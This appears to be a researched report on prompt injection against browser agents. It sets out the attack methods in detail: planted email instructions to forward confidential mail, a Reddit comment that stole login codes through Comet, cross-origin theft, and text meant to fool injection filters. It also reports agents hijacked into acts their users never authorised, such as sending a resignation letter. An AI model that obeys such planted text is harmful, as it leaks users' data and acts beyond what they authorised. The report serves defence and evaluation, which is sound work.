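# Defending browser agents against prompt injection, and how far to trust reports of zero successful attacks

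## What is prompt injection, and why are browser agents exposed to it?

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome all include one. People use them for chores such as answering email, searching for flights or filling in forms. A central security problem with these agents is prompt injection, in which someone puts text into a page, email or document that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it were the user's instruction.

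The term "prompt injection" predates browser agent products. Software developer Simon Willison proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, followed instructions in a passage instead of translating it. Those injections were direct, meaning the attacker types straight into the system. Five months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in data that someone else's system will later retrieve, and so needs no access to that system. The indirect form is the one that threatens people who browse, and from here on "prompt injection" refers only to that form.

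### The agent loop

Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents on its Gemini models, describes the loop in which an agent works. The developer's software sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current page. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a click at certain coordinates, a scroll or some typing. The software carries out the action in a real browser and sends back a new screenshot, and the model proposes the next action. The loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. In the guide's example, the user wants a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii, and the model proposes a click on the search box, with a short note explaining the click.

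The model proposes each action, and ordinary software executes or blocks it, which leaves room for checks before anything happens in the browser. The model needs to see the page to propose sensible actions, so its input on every turn includes the page alongside the user's request. Over a long task, that input can include text from many people the user has never heard of.

Agents also differ in how they read a page. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents and inferred from their behaviour that some agents read a page's underlying code, while some see parts of a page only as an image. An agent that reads the code may take in text that never appears on the user's screen.

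### Why the model cannot tell an order from a piece of text

A language model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Developers insert labels to mark the source of each part of the sequence: the developer, the user, the model itself, or a "tool", which is the label for outside material such as a web page. The labels also indicate which sources have more authority. The model should treat text under the tool label as information and never follow it as instructions.

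The labels, however, are just more input. To study how models represent the speaker internally, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to identify which label a passage was under from a model's internal activity. They used identical passages under every label so that the classifiers couldn't learn anything from style. When they then gave the models passages whose style and label disagreed, the classifiers' outputs matched the style. In their account, style counts for more than the developer's label, and an attacker controls the style. Outsiders can't simply repeat this measurement on the closed models behind most commercial agents, because it requires access to a model's internals, but the result fits the way those agents fail.

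The same gap exists one level lower. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that a standard model uses the same embedding for instructions and for data, and proposes to change this. In a standard model, the word "forward" starts out as the same numbers whether it appears in a user's request or a stranger's email.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack that has been around for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's input, a visitor who types SQL where the site expects a name can run commands on the database. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the input separately, so the database engine never treats the input as a command, whatever it contains. In a 2022 post, Willison hoped that language models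 could similarly accept instructions and data as separate inputs. By April 2023 he had updated the post to call this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally clean fix. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so there is no such difference to enforce. Training a model to put instructions first, or marking which part of the input is data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully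 mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

David C instead suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can't fix this one and should plan as if an attacker may be able to do anything the model can do.

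That claim is about the model, and the system built around it need not be just as confusable. David C's own advice is to rely mainly on safeguards in ordinary, predictable code, which limit what the system can do regardless of what the model outputs. Whether such safeguards can work on the open web without ruining the agent's usefulness is a separate and harder question.

### One email, two harms

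Anthropic gave an example in November 2025. A user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor enquiry, but it also contains instructions, invisible to the user, to forward emails containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies.

The agent opens the vendor's message because the task requires it, which adds the message to the model's input alongside the user's request. If the model mistakes the planted text for an instruction, it proposes finding the confidential emails and forwarding them, and the software executes those proposals like any others unless a check blocks them. The agent then returns to the drafts, so the user gets what they asked for and may not notice that anything else happened.

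In this example, the agent took an action the user never authorised, and private data reached someone who should not have it. Either harm can occur alone. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent, following a planted email, instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The action was harmful even though no private data leaked. Data can also leak through an ordinary action, such as typing a summary of a page into a web form. The harm then comes entirely from what the summary contains and who receives it.

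The difference matters when defending the agent. Asking the user to confirm before any email goes out might well catch the resignation letter, but doing so before every form field would make the agent pointless. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also note, from earlier research on security warnings, that people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

### What the browser adds

Prompt injection also affects systems other than browser agents. David C gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it. A browser agent is more exposed because it reads many kinds of content and can take many different actions, while the recruiting system reads one kind of document and produces one kind of answer.

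A browser agent reads pages that anyone can publish, and a single page usually has more than one author. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a summary of a forum page where one hostile comment sits deep in a long thread. The forum itself may be honest and well known to the user, so advice to stick to trusted sites doesn't help much. Advertisements and embedded documents add more authors. OpenAI lists attachments, calendar invites, shared documents and social media posts among the other places where an agent may encounter untrusted instructions, and describes the exposed surface as effectively unbounded.

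An agent working inside the user's browser can also act through the user's accounts. Websites recognise a returning user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. The agent sends the same cookies, so a bank or mail service treats its clicks as the user's. In all seven browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, the agents saw pages personalised for the user, although one first needed a setting that let it use the user's logins. An attacker who steers such an agent could, depending on the account, make it send money, forward mail or delete files without having to steal a password.

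### Origins, and how an agent gets around them

Browsers already have a defence against hostile pages that has held up rather well. It rests on the origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. The scheme is the "http" or "https" at the front, the host is the site's name, and the port is a number that identifies a service on the host's machine. Under the internet standard on the subject, *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), two pages share an origin if they have the same scheme, host and port, even if the rest of their addresses differ. Changing "http" to "https", adding "www" to the front of the host's name, or using a different port gives a different origin.

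The same-origin policy is the set of rules that keeps origins apart. Its purpose, according to *Same Origin Policy*, a page from W3C, the web's main standards body, is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. If a user has a bank's page open in one tab and an attacker's page in another, the browser stops scripts on the attacker's page from reading the balance in the bank's tab or pressing its buttons. Barth explains that a page may generally send information to another origin but not read from it; a browser that blocked all sending across origins would also block links.

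These rules restrict pages and the scripts in them. The user is still free to read a number on the bank's site and type it into any other site, and a browser agent has the same freedom. When the agent reads one site and types into another, no script has crossed an origin, so the browser has no reason to block it. An attacker whose scripts are blocked by the policy can therefore try to trick the agent into moving the data instead. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that where an agent can act across sites like this, the same-origin policy protects the user only as well as the agent resists prompt injection. This is weaker than a rule the browser enforces in code, because a model only tends to resist.

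They describe three attacks, two of which match the harms in the email example. In cross-origin data theft, a hostile page gets the agent to read something from another site and bring it back. In cross-origin action forgery, the hostile page gets the agent to act on the other site, for example by submitting a form. This resembles an older web attack, cross-site request forgery, which exploits a page's freedom to send requests to other sites. The agent version can go further because the agent can also read the other site's response and continue from there. The third attack, cross-origin chat memory poisoning, needs no planted instruction. A phishing site gives a false phone number for the user's bank, the number stays in the agent's chat history, and the agent may repeat it when the user later asks how to reach the bank.

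Applying the same-origin policy to the agent as well would help, but an origin identifies which server a text came from, and a defence against prompt injection depends on who wrote it. The policy would not stop Anthropic's email attack, because the vendor's message, the confidential emails and the "forward" button all belong to the user's webmail, which can easily be a single origin. Barth described a limit of origins in 2011 with the example of a university where students host their pages under one shared host name, which puts every student's site in the same origin, whether they want that or not.

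### How testers count attacks

In tests of prompt injection, a scenario is one test situation, with a task from the user, a web environment and a goal for the attacker. An attempt is one try at an attack within a scenario, and a scenario may allow many. The attack success rate is either the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the goal or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The two rates can differ widely, and it is not always clear which one a published figure is.

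*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much repeated attempts can help an attacker. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, which uses "agent hijacking" to mean prompt injection against agents. CAISI staff tested five attacker's goals in AgentDojo, a simulated office and banking environment. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% with 25 attempts each. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion cases (0.43²⁵ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The chances must therefore have been very uneven, with some attacks succeeding easily and others failing repeatedly.

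The average also gives the five goals equal weight, though some would harm the user far more than others. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

Test results also depend on how the attacks are chosen. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written beforehand, while an adaptive attacker, human or automated, changes the attack after seeing how the defended system responds. CAISI ran both kinds of attack against the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team that included testers from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the user tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back for the measurement. The model is long out of date, so the percentages are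 weak evidence about today's agents, but the static test alone would have understated the attack success rate by a factor of about seven.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) reports on a later, larger exercise, a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in scenarios that included coding and computer use. Contestants successfully attacked every model at least once, but that does not imply a high success rate. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and capability alone did not explain the differences.

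## What have incidents and outside tests shown about browsers in use?

CAISI's exercises tested models, but a commercial browser also includes software that determines what the agent can read, where it can click and when it has to ask the user. Outsiders have been testing these products since 2025 and have stolen their own test data through several of the best-known ones. Security companies have also searched the live web for injections that researchers did not plant. They have found thousands, but the main reports do not identify any user who was harmed.

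### Seven browsers and the boundary between sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the latest stable version of each product in late January and early February 2026. They assumed that prompt injection sometimes succeeds and asked what an attacker could then reach.

The researchers did the tests by hand. One test page stated that someone called Alice liked cats. It also contained a frame, an area where one page displays another (advertisements often appear this way). The framed page came from a different origin and stated that Alice liked horses. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read both pages, which the same-origin policy would not let a script on either page do.

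They recorded a capability as present if they saw it even once, and recorded a "no" only after trying at least three times in fresh chats. A "yes" is therefore reliable, but a "no" could be wrong because it rests on only a handful of failed tries. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode, so the seven browsers give eight rows.

| Browser agent | Reads a framed page from another site | Reads another site's tab | Reads a typed password | Types into pages for the user |
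|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | No | Only by switching to agent mode, with permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
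| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The cross-site data theft the researchers envisioned requires an agent that can read a framed page from another site and type what it has read into a form. Four of the seven browsers could do both: Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Copilot could read other tabs freely but could not type into a page, so this attack would not work on it.

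The researchers carried out the theft on only one of the four, Atlas. When the user asked for a summary of a page, the agent put text from the other site into a form that sent it to the attacker. The outer page could steal from the frame, and the frame could steal from the outer page. The second case is more worrying. Sites with private data usually block other sites from framing them, or appear in the frame without the user's login, but many legitimate sites carry advertisements. A hostile advertisement on a webmail page would be in a position to steal from that page.

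The researchers found no working injection for Gemini, Claude for Chrome or Comet, but they did not try very hard because developing attacks was not their aim. They ran one basic test in which the user's request told the agent to do whatever the page said. Atlas complied, while the other three refused and cited rules against following instructions in web content. The test is weak evidence about security because an agent that complied was also doing what its user had asked.

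The researchers ran Atlas with access to the user's logins and Claude for Chrome in a mode that lets it act without asking each time. People use these settings, but someone with more cautious settings would have been less exposed.

Some of the restrictions in the table are probably harder to bypass than others. In Firefox, when the user clicks a button, the browser itself builds the request from the outer page's text and leaves out any frames, so an injection cannot make the model reveal framed text it never received. The restriction in Atlas's ordinary mode is less certain. Atlas sometimes included framed text in its summaries in early trials, but had stopped by the official tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that this restriction depends on the model's behaviour, in which case a better attack might get around it.

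Claude for Chrome, an extension with permission to act on every site, could run its own code inside a page, which the other agents could not do. The researchers got it to alter an outer page in response to text in a frame, although the user had to confirm first. On the project's website, they single it out for caution, and in the paper they recommend that users avoid browser agents in general for now.

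### How the makers responded

All seven makers had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Roesner and Kohlbrenner received "thoughtful responses" from Brave, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not replied when the paper came out, but a later University of Washington press release lists Perplexity among those that declined. The researchers report no fix by any of the seven. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes one of the browsers they tested, partly funded the work.

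OpenAI had a point, since the researchers themselves describe the injection in their Atlas demonstration as simplified. But their main finding is about access, which a browser maker can restrict without waiting for someone to demonstrate a perfect attack.

The study also shows how quickly such results go out of date. When it began, Gemini in Chrome could not type into a page. After Google released Auto Browse in late January 2026, Chrome had both of the abilities that the theft requires. An update can also remove an ability, so the table describes the products only as they were during a period of about two weeks.

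### What testers did to Comet

Comet has an unusually long public record, partly because Perplexity paid for some of the testing. Before launch, it hired the security consultancy Trail of Bits to attack the browser. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, February 2026) describes the audit, which took place in April 2025. The auditors built five working exploits. In each one, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the agent sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the company closed these gaps before launch.

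Three months after the audit, a security engineer at Brave found another vulnerability. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that requires only posting a comment on Reddit. When a Comet user asked for a summary of the thread, the agent collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from their Gmail, then posted both where the attacker could read them, with no further action from the user. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

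Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity had a first fix two days later, but Brave retested it the next day and found it incomplete. On 13 August a further test indicated that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its post on 20 August. Brave later added a note to the post saying that more testing had shown Comet was still not fully protected against this kind of attack.

For at least a week, a competent outside team believed the problem was solved because its attack had failed against the fix, but it had tested only the attacks it thought to try. Similarly, Perplexity closed the gaps that Trail of Bits found in its audit, yet by July asking for a summary could once again send the contents of a user's Gmail to an attacker.

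Brave's second post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, reported further flaws in Comet and other AI browsers and called the problem systemic. Willison (2025) noted that the post didn't make clear whether the makers had fixed them. CyberScoop reported on flaws that Zenity, another security company, had found in Comet. One let an attacker take over the user's password manager if the user was already signed in to it. Zenity told Perplexity in 2025, and a fix came in February 2026.

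Comet's long record of incidents does not show that it is the least safe of these browsers. It launched before Atlas and attracted a lot of attention, and its maker allowed an unflattering audit to be published. Atlas drew similar attention, and within about two months of its October 2025 launch, Fortune (2025) reported that several researchers had manipulated its agent with a few hidden words. Other makers have been less open. In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* described working exploits against several browsers without naming them, because their makers had declined to coordinate on disclosure. Users of those browsers can't tell that the findings apply to them.

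### One attack, six products

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack that worked on all six products it tested: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. A hostile page got each agent to copy login credentials from a code repository where the user was signed in and send them to the attacker. The credentials were a harmless file in a test account. LayerX doesn't say how many attempts it made, so the result shows only that the attack worked at least once on each product.

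LayerX had told most of the makers in October 2025, and Anthropic in January 2026. By its account, the position in June 2026 was as follows:

- OpenAI had fixed the flaw in Atlas. LayerX gives no date for the fix.
- Anthropic had tried to fix it, and the patch had failed.
- Perplexity had closed the report without acting on it.
- The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma had not replied.

This is only one side's account. Mascellino (2026) wrote in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that Infosecurity Magazine had contacted the makers, but the article includes no replies. Perplexity may have had a reason for closing the report, or may have changed Comet since.

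LayerX also has a commercial interest in its findings. When Akamai bought the company, LayerX described its business as including "real-time AI usage control", and a report that AI browsers leak passwords helps sell that. Brave was building its own agent when it published on Comet. Neither interest makes the findings false, and Perplexity's fixes suggest that it took Brave's report seriously. The bias is in what gets published, because a company that tries for a week to break a browser and fails is unlikely to write about it. A count of published attacks therefore can't show which browser is safest, or whether browsers are getting safer.

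A demonstration also cannot give an attack success rate. It proves that a flaw existed in one version of a product under the tester's settings, but not how often the attack would work on another day or with slightly different text. Trail of Bits found that one of its exploits depended on an accidental detail of the wording. When the auditors tidied up the text, the agent recognised it as fraudulent and ignored it. If they had written the tidy version first, they might have recorded a successful defence.

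### Injections on live sites

The examples so far all come from researchers using their own accounts. To find out what real attackers are doing, several groups have searched the public web for planted instructions.

The largest published count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most of the injections used one of a few recurring templates. About 70% were in parts of a page's code that a browser never displays, so they were meant for machines. Many had aims other than theft, such as keeping AI crawlers away from a site's content, improving the site owner's reputation or detecting bots.

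One in 100,000 is a low rate, but an agent follows search results and links rather than picking pages at random. Some attackers work to raise their search rankings for that reason.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorted the injections it had detected by the attacker's goal. The largest group, 28.6%, was meant only to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% were meant to destroy data, and 6.2% to trigger unauthorised payments or purchases. Individual pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam advertisement with 24 separate injections aimed at AI systems that review adverts. It says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad-checking system.

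Unit 42 grades these injections by the harm they would do if they worked, because it has little information about which ones do. So an instruction to delete a database counts as "critical" even if nothing suggests that an agent could carry it out. Google found similar instructions when it searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. But it thought the destructive ones were unlikely to succeed and that most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or playing pranks. The few attempts at data theft were cruder than attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

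Google's interpretation seems the better guide to the danger at the time, because Google considered how competent the attempts were. However, the archive leaves out most social media, where anyone can plant text on a trusted site, as Brave did on Reddit. Google also saw detections in its malicious category rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and it expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

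Some attempts already appear to be run as a business. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (mid-2026) describes a site that posed as software documentation and told visiting agents to buy a licence for about $3. Its owner had linked ten code repositories to similar sites. Another site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to get AI systems to recommend it as the real DeBank.

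Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent, running 26 models in turn. Four of the models paid for the fake licence. Two judged the false DeBank site genuine, each in a different set-up, but none did when they could compare it with the real site. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong, because its agent had a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran in a sandbox with no real money. The tests show that the planted text could work on some models, but not that it had worked on anyone's browser.

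### Was anyone harmed?

The closest thing to evidence of a victim is that the cryptocurrency wallet behind the fake licence had received payments. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* confirms that none matched the small sum the site requested, and Zscaler thinks the money may have come from earlier schemes. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an AI agent had paid, because the site showed human visitors the same demand.

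*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in OECD's incident database, states that the two campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's report does not support that claim, and the entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated. Anyone using such databases to count incidents would count this one as a theft.

Unit 42, Google and Zscaler do not identify any user who lost money or data because a browser agent obeyed a planted instruction. This is limited reassurance, because a web scan finds the page but does not detect the agents that read it, and a user may notice nothing wrong if the agent finishes its task normally. Browser makers are better placed to look for successful attacks. For example, Trail of Bits' audit found that Perplexity's servers host Comet's chat and agent sessions, so those servers could hold evidence of a successful attack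 on a Comet user that outsiders cannot see.

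## How well do trained resistance and filters protect a browser agent?

The makers of browser agents have mostly responded to attacks like these by training the model to ignore planted instructions and by adding filters meant to catch attacks before they reach the model or harmful actions before the agent takes them. Both defences have improved a great deal since 2024, but they still miss some attacks, and nobody can list in advance which ones.

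### Teaching a model whose instructions count

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, but it doesn't do much. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning on two agents, using attacks on shopping, travel and news pages. Attacks on an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded in 84% to 97% of cases without the warning and 86% to 93% with it. For an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the warning made attacks less successful on the news pages but more successful on the shopping pages. Both models are old, but the weakness is easy to understand, since the warning is only more text in the model's input.

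In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in a model's input. Training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists the levels as system, developer, user and tool responses, with web pages in the lowest group.

Other researchers changed the format of the outside text. Spotlighting, from Microsoft in 2024, marks that text, for instance by putting a special character between the words, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey text marked this way. StruQ, from the University of California, Berkeley, puts the request and the data in separate slots with reserved markers between them, and strips any copies of the markers from the data. It also trains the model on examples where the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it.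 SecAlign, a successor from Berkeley and Meta, shows the model two answers to each such example and trains it to prefer the one that does what the user asked.

StruQ comes close to the separate inputs for instructions and data that Willison hoped for in 2022. Ordinary software keeps the two apart, but the model still reads them as one sequence and has only learned to treat the data differently. Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh the developer's labels, which is a reason to expect that the model will sometimes follow instructions in the data.

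Web pages contain many instructions that a browser agent has to follow, such as how to format a date on a form or which box to tick before continuing. Training therefore has to teach the model which instructions serve the user's task, and an attacker can try to make a harmful instruction look like one of those.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means finding attacks that work on a model and then training the model to resist them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used it. The company used automated attacks to try to make Gemini send a user's private information to an outsider. The attacks had no advance access to that information. Google DeepMind ran them continuously against successive versions of Gemini and used the results to improve Gemini 2.5.

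Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably hurting its other abilities, which many researchers had doubted. Greater general ability did not replace this training, because models that followed instructions more faithfully were sometimes easier to hijack. The team also tested add-on defences, including spotlighting, and found that many of those that did well on a static test failed when the attacker made small changes. They call adversarial training "clearly not sufficient" by itself, since no one can enumerate every possible attack.

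OpenAI built a similar process around Atlas in 2025. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, to train a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model could try an injection in a simulation, receive the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the injection. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, and it counts on this advantage to find attacks before they do. The attacking model produced the resignation-letter example and could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.

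Whenever the attacking model finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and may also change the monitoring or other safeguards. One such update had reached all Atlas users by late December 2025. The announcement gives no figure for how much the update helped.

OpenAI published much more about the next stage, which uses an attacking model called GPT-Red. OpenAI described GPT-Red in July 2026 and keeps it for internal use. It is meant to test new models and to supply attacks for training them. Wallace and colleagues used roughly as much computing power on it as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. In each round of training, the defending model works on an ordinary agent task, and GPT-Red can alter one limited piece of outside content, such as an advertisement on a page. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defending model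 earns one if it resists and still finishes the user's task. Both learn from the result, so each faces a stronger opponent as training goes on.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the technical paper, compares it with human contestants on scenarios from a 2025 public competition. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. It also compromised a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and used it to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

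OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards that surround the model in a product. GPT-5.6 did less well on harder test sets that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training, including the stronger half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks. It resisted an average of just over 50% to 89% of these attacks, depending on the set, though errors in the test labels account for some of the failures.

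The announcement gives more prominence to results for direct injection, where the attacker types straight into the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test it failed one-sixth as often as the best model of four months earlier. Neither figure measures resistance to a hostile web page. The more relevant result is the model's score above 97% on several tests covering browsing and developer tools. OpenAI also reports that the model's ordinary capabilities did not suffer.

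In most of these results, GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks, so an attacker that works differently might do better. There is some evidence that one did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, using injections optimised against a Claude model. The injections succeeded in 19% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran without an approval check. Anthropic is a competitor and commissioned the test, so its choice of set-up deserves some suspicion, but 19% is still much higher than 4%.

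Anthropic trains its models on injections planted in simulated web pages. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in agent safety tests, the model improved most over the previous Opus model in resisting prompt injection, including in browser use.

### Filters on what the agent reads

A filter is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that checks whether a page contains an injection. It can miss an attack or flag a harmless page. Either error rate means little alone, because a filter that flagged every page would never miss an attack. Researchers often report recall, the share of malicious pages that the filter flags, and precision, the share of flagged pages that are malicious.

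Perplexity's BrowseSafe checks the output of any tool that can bring in outside content. It cuts long pages into pieces and checks them in parallel while the agent plans its next step. If any piece looks malicious, BrowseSafe treats the whole page that way, and the agent receives a notice in place of the page. The notice leaves out the details of the attack, partly so that the attacker can't use them to improve the attack.

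Zhang and colleagues built 14,719 sample pages for training and testing, modelled on content that a production browser agent had handled. They kept 3,680 for the test, about half of them malicious. Like real pages, the samples contain plenty of harmless text that looks like a command. BrowseSafe had a recall of 84.1% and a precision of 97.8%, for a combined (F1) score of 0.904 out of 1. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863 but took more than 20 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe's median delay was under a second. Zhang and colleagues aimed for false alarms on 1% of harmless pages, but the published precision and recall imply nearly 2%.

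BrowseSafe missed about one malicious page in six, on test pages that resembled its training pages. When the researchers left certain ways of placing an attack in a page out of the training data, its F1 score on attacks placed in those ways fell to 0.788. They also found that detectors in general did better on text hidden in a page's code than on text worked into its visible content. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on live sites were hidden in code, so filters may do well against today's crude attempts, but attackers can change where they put the text.

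BrowseSafe reads only text, so it can't catch an instruction that appears only in an image. Two filters from teams led by the National University of Singapore also read the screenshot. One of them, WebAgentGuard, from April 2026, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues trained it on pages that GPT-5 had generated and tested it on 1,000 more of the same kind. The larger of its two versions caught 98.4% of the attacks and raised no false alarms.

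*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed a month later, from an overlapping team. The team trained its filter on about 177,000 examples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms, such as email and social media, and then on attacks aimed at the filter itself. A filter reads the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker can include text meant to make the filter pass the page as safe.

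In an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, WebAgentGuard mostly withstood one fixed text of this kind. When Cao and colleagues placed other such texts in the page code, WebAgentGuard's recall on their test dropped from 85% to 23%. WARD caught every attack in that comparison, but an attacker with up to ten attempts per test case still got past it in roughly 3% to 6% of cases.

| Filter | Attacks caught, makers' own test | Attacks caught, WARD's test | False alarms | Time per check |
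|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 19.4% | Nearly 2% of harmless pages in its own test | Under 1 second |
| WebAgentGuard (larger version) | 98.4% | 85.2% | None on 500 harmless pages in its own test; 13.1% of steps on WebArena | 3.2 seconds |
| WARD (larger version) | 99.7% | 99.7% | About 1.3% of harmless pages in its own test; 0.25% of steps on WebArena | Less than the agent takes per step |

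A maker's own test can be misleading. WebAgentGuard raised no false alarms on its makers' test of 500 harmless pages written by GPT-5, but it flagged about one step in eight on WebArena, a set of ordinary web tasks with no attacks, where every alarm is false. By Cao and colleagues' measure, these false alarms reduced the agent's performance by 7.9%, compared with 0.25% for WARD.

The 19.4% score is unfair to BrowseSafe, which doesn't read screenshots, because some of WARD's attacks appear only there. But WebAgentGuard does read screenshots, and it also did worse when another team tested it. Its larger version caught 88% to 94% of attacks on three outside benchmarks in its own paper, but only 76% to 85% on the same three in the WARD paper. WARD's near-perfect scores all come from its own developers, and given these results, another team's test would probably produce lower ones.

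### A 1% false-alarm rate when attacks are rare

In these tests about half the pages were malicious. On the live web the share is tiny, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose a filter catches 90% of malicious pages and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. If *p* is the share of pages that are malicious, the share of alarms that are real is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

When a filter catches 90% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are real depends on how common malicious pages are. If half the pages are malicious, 99% of the alarms are real. If one in a thousand is, about 8% are real. At one in 100,000, roughly the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found, a million pages would include ten malicious ones. The filter would catch nine of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.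 Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.25% would still leave about 2,500 false alarms for the nine malicious pages caught.

For a single user, false alarms mean interrupted tasks. If a task involves 20 harmless pages and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering an alarm, about 18% of tasks will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

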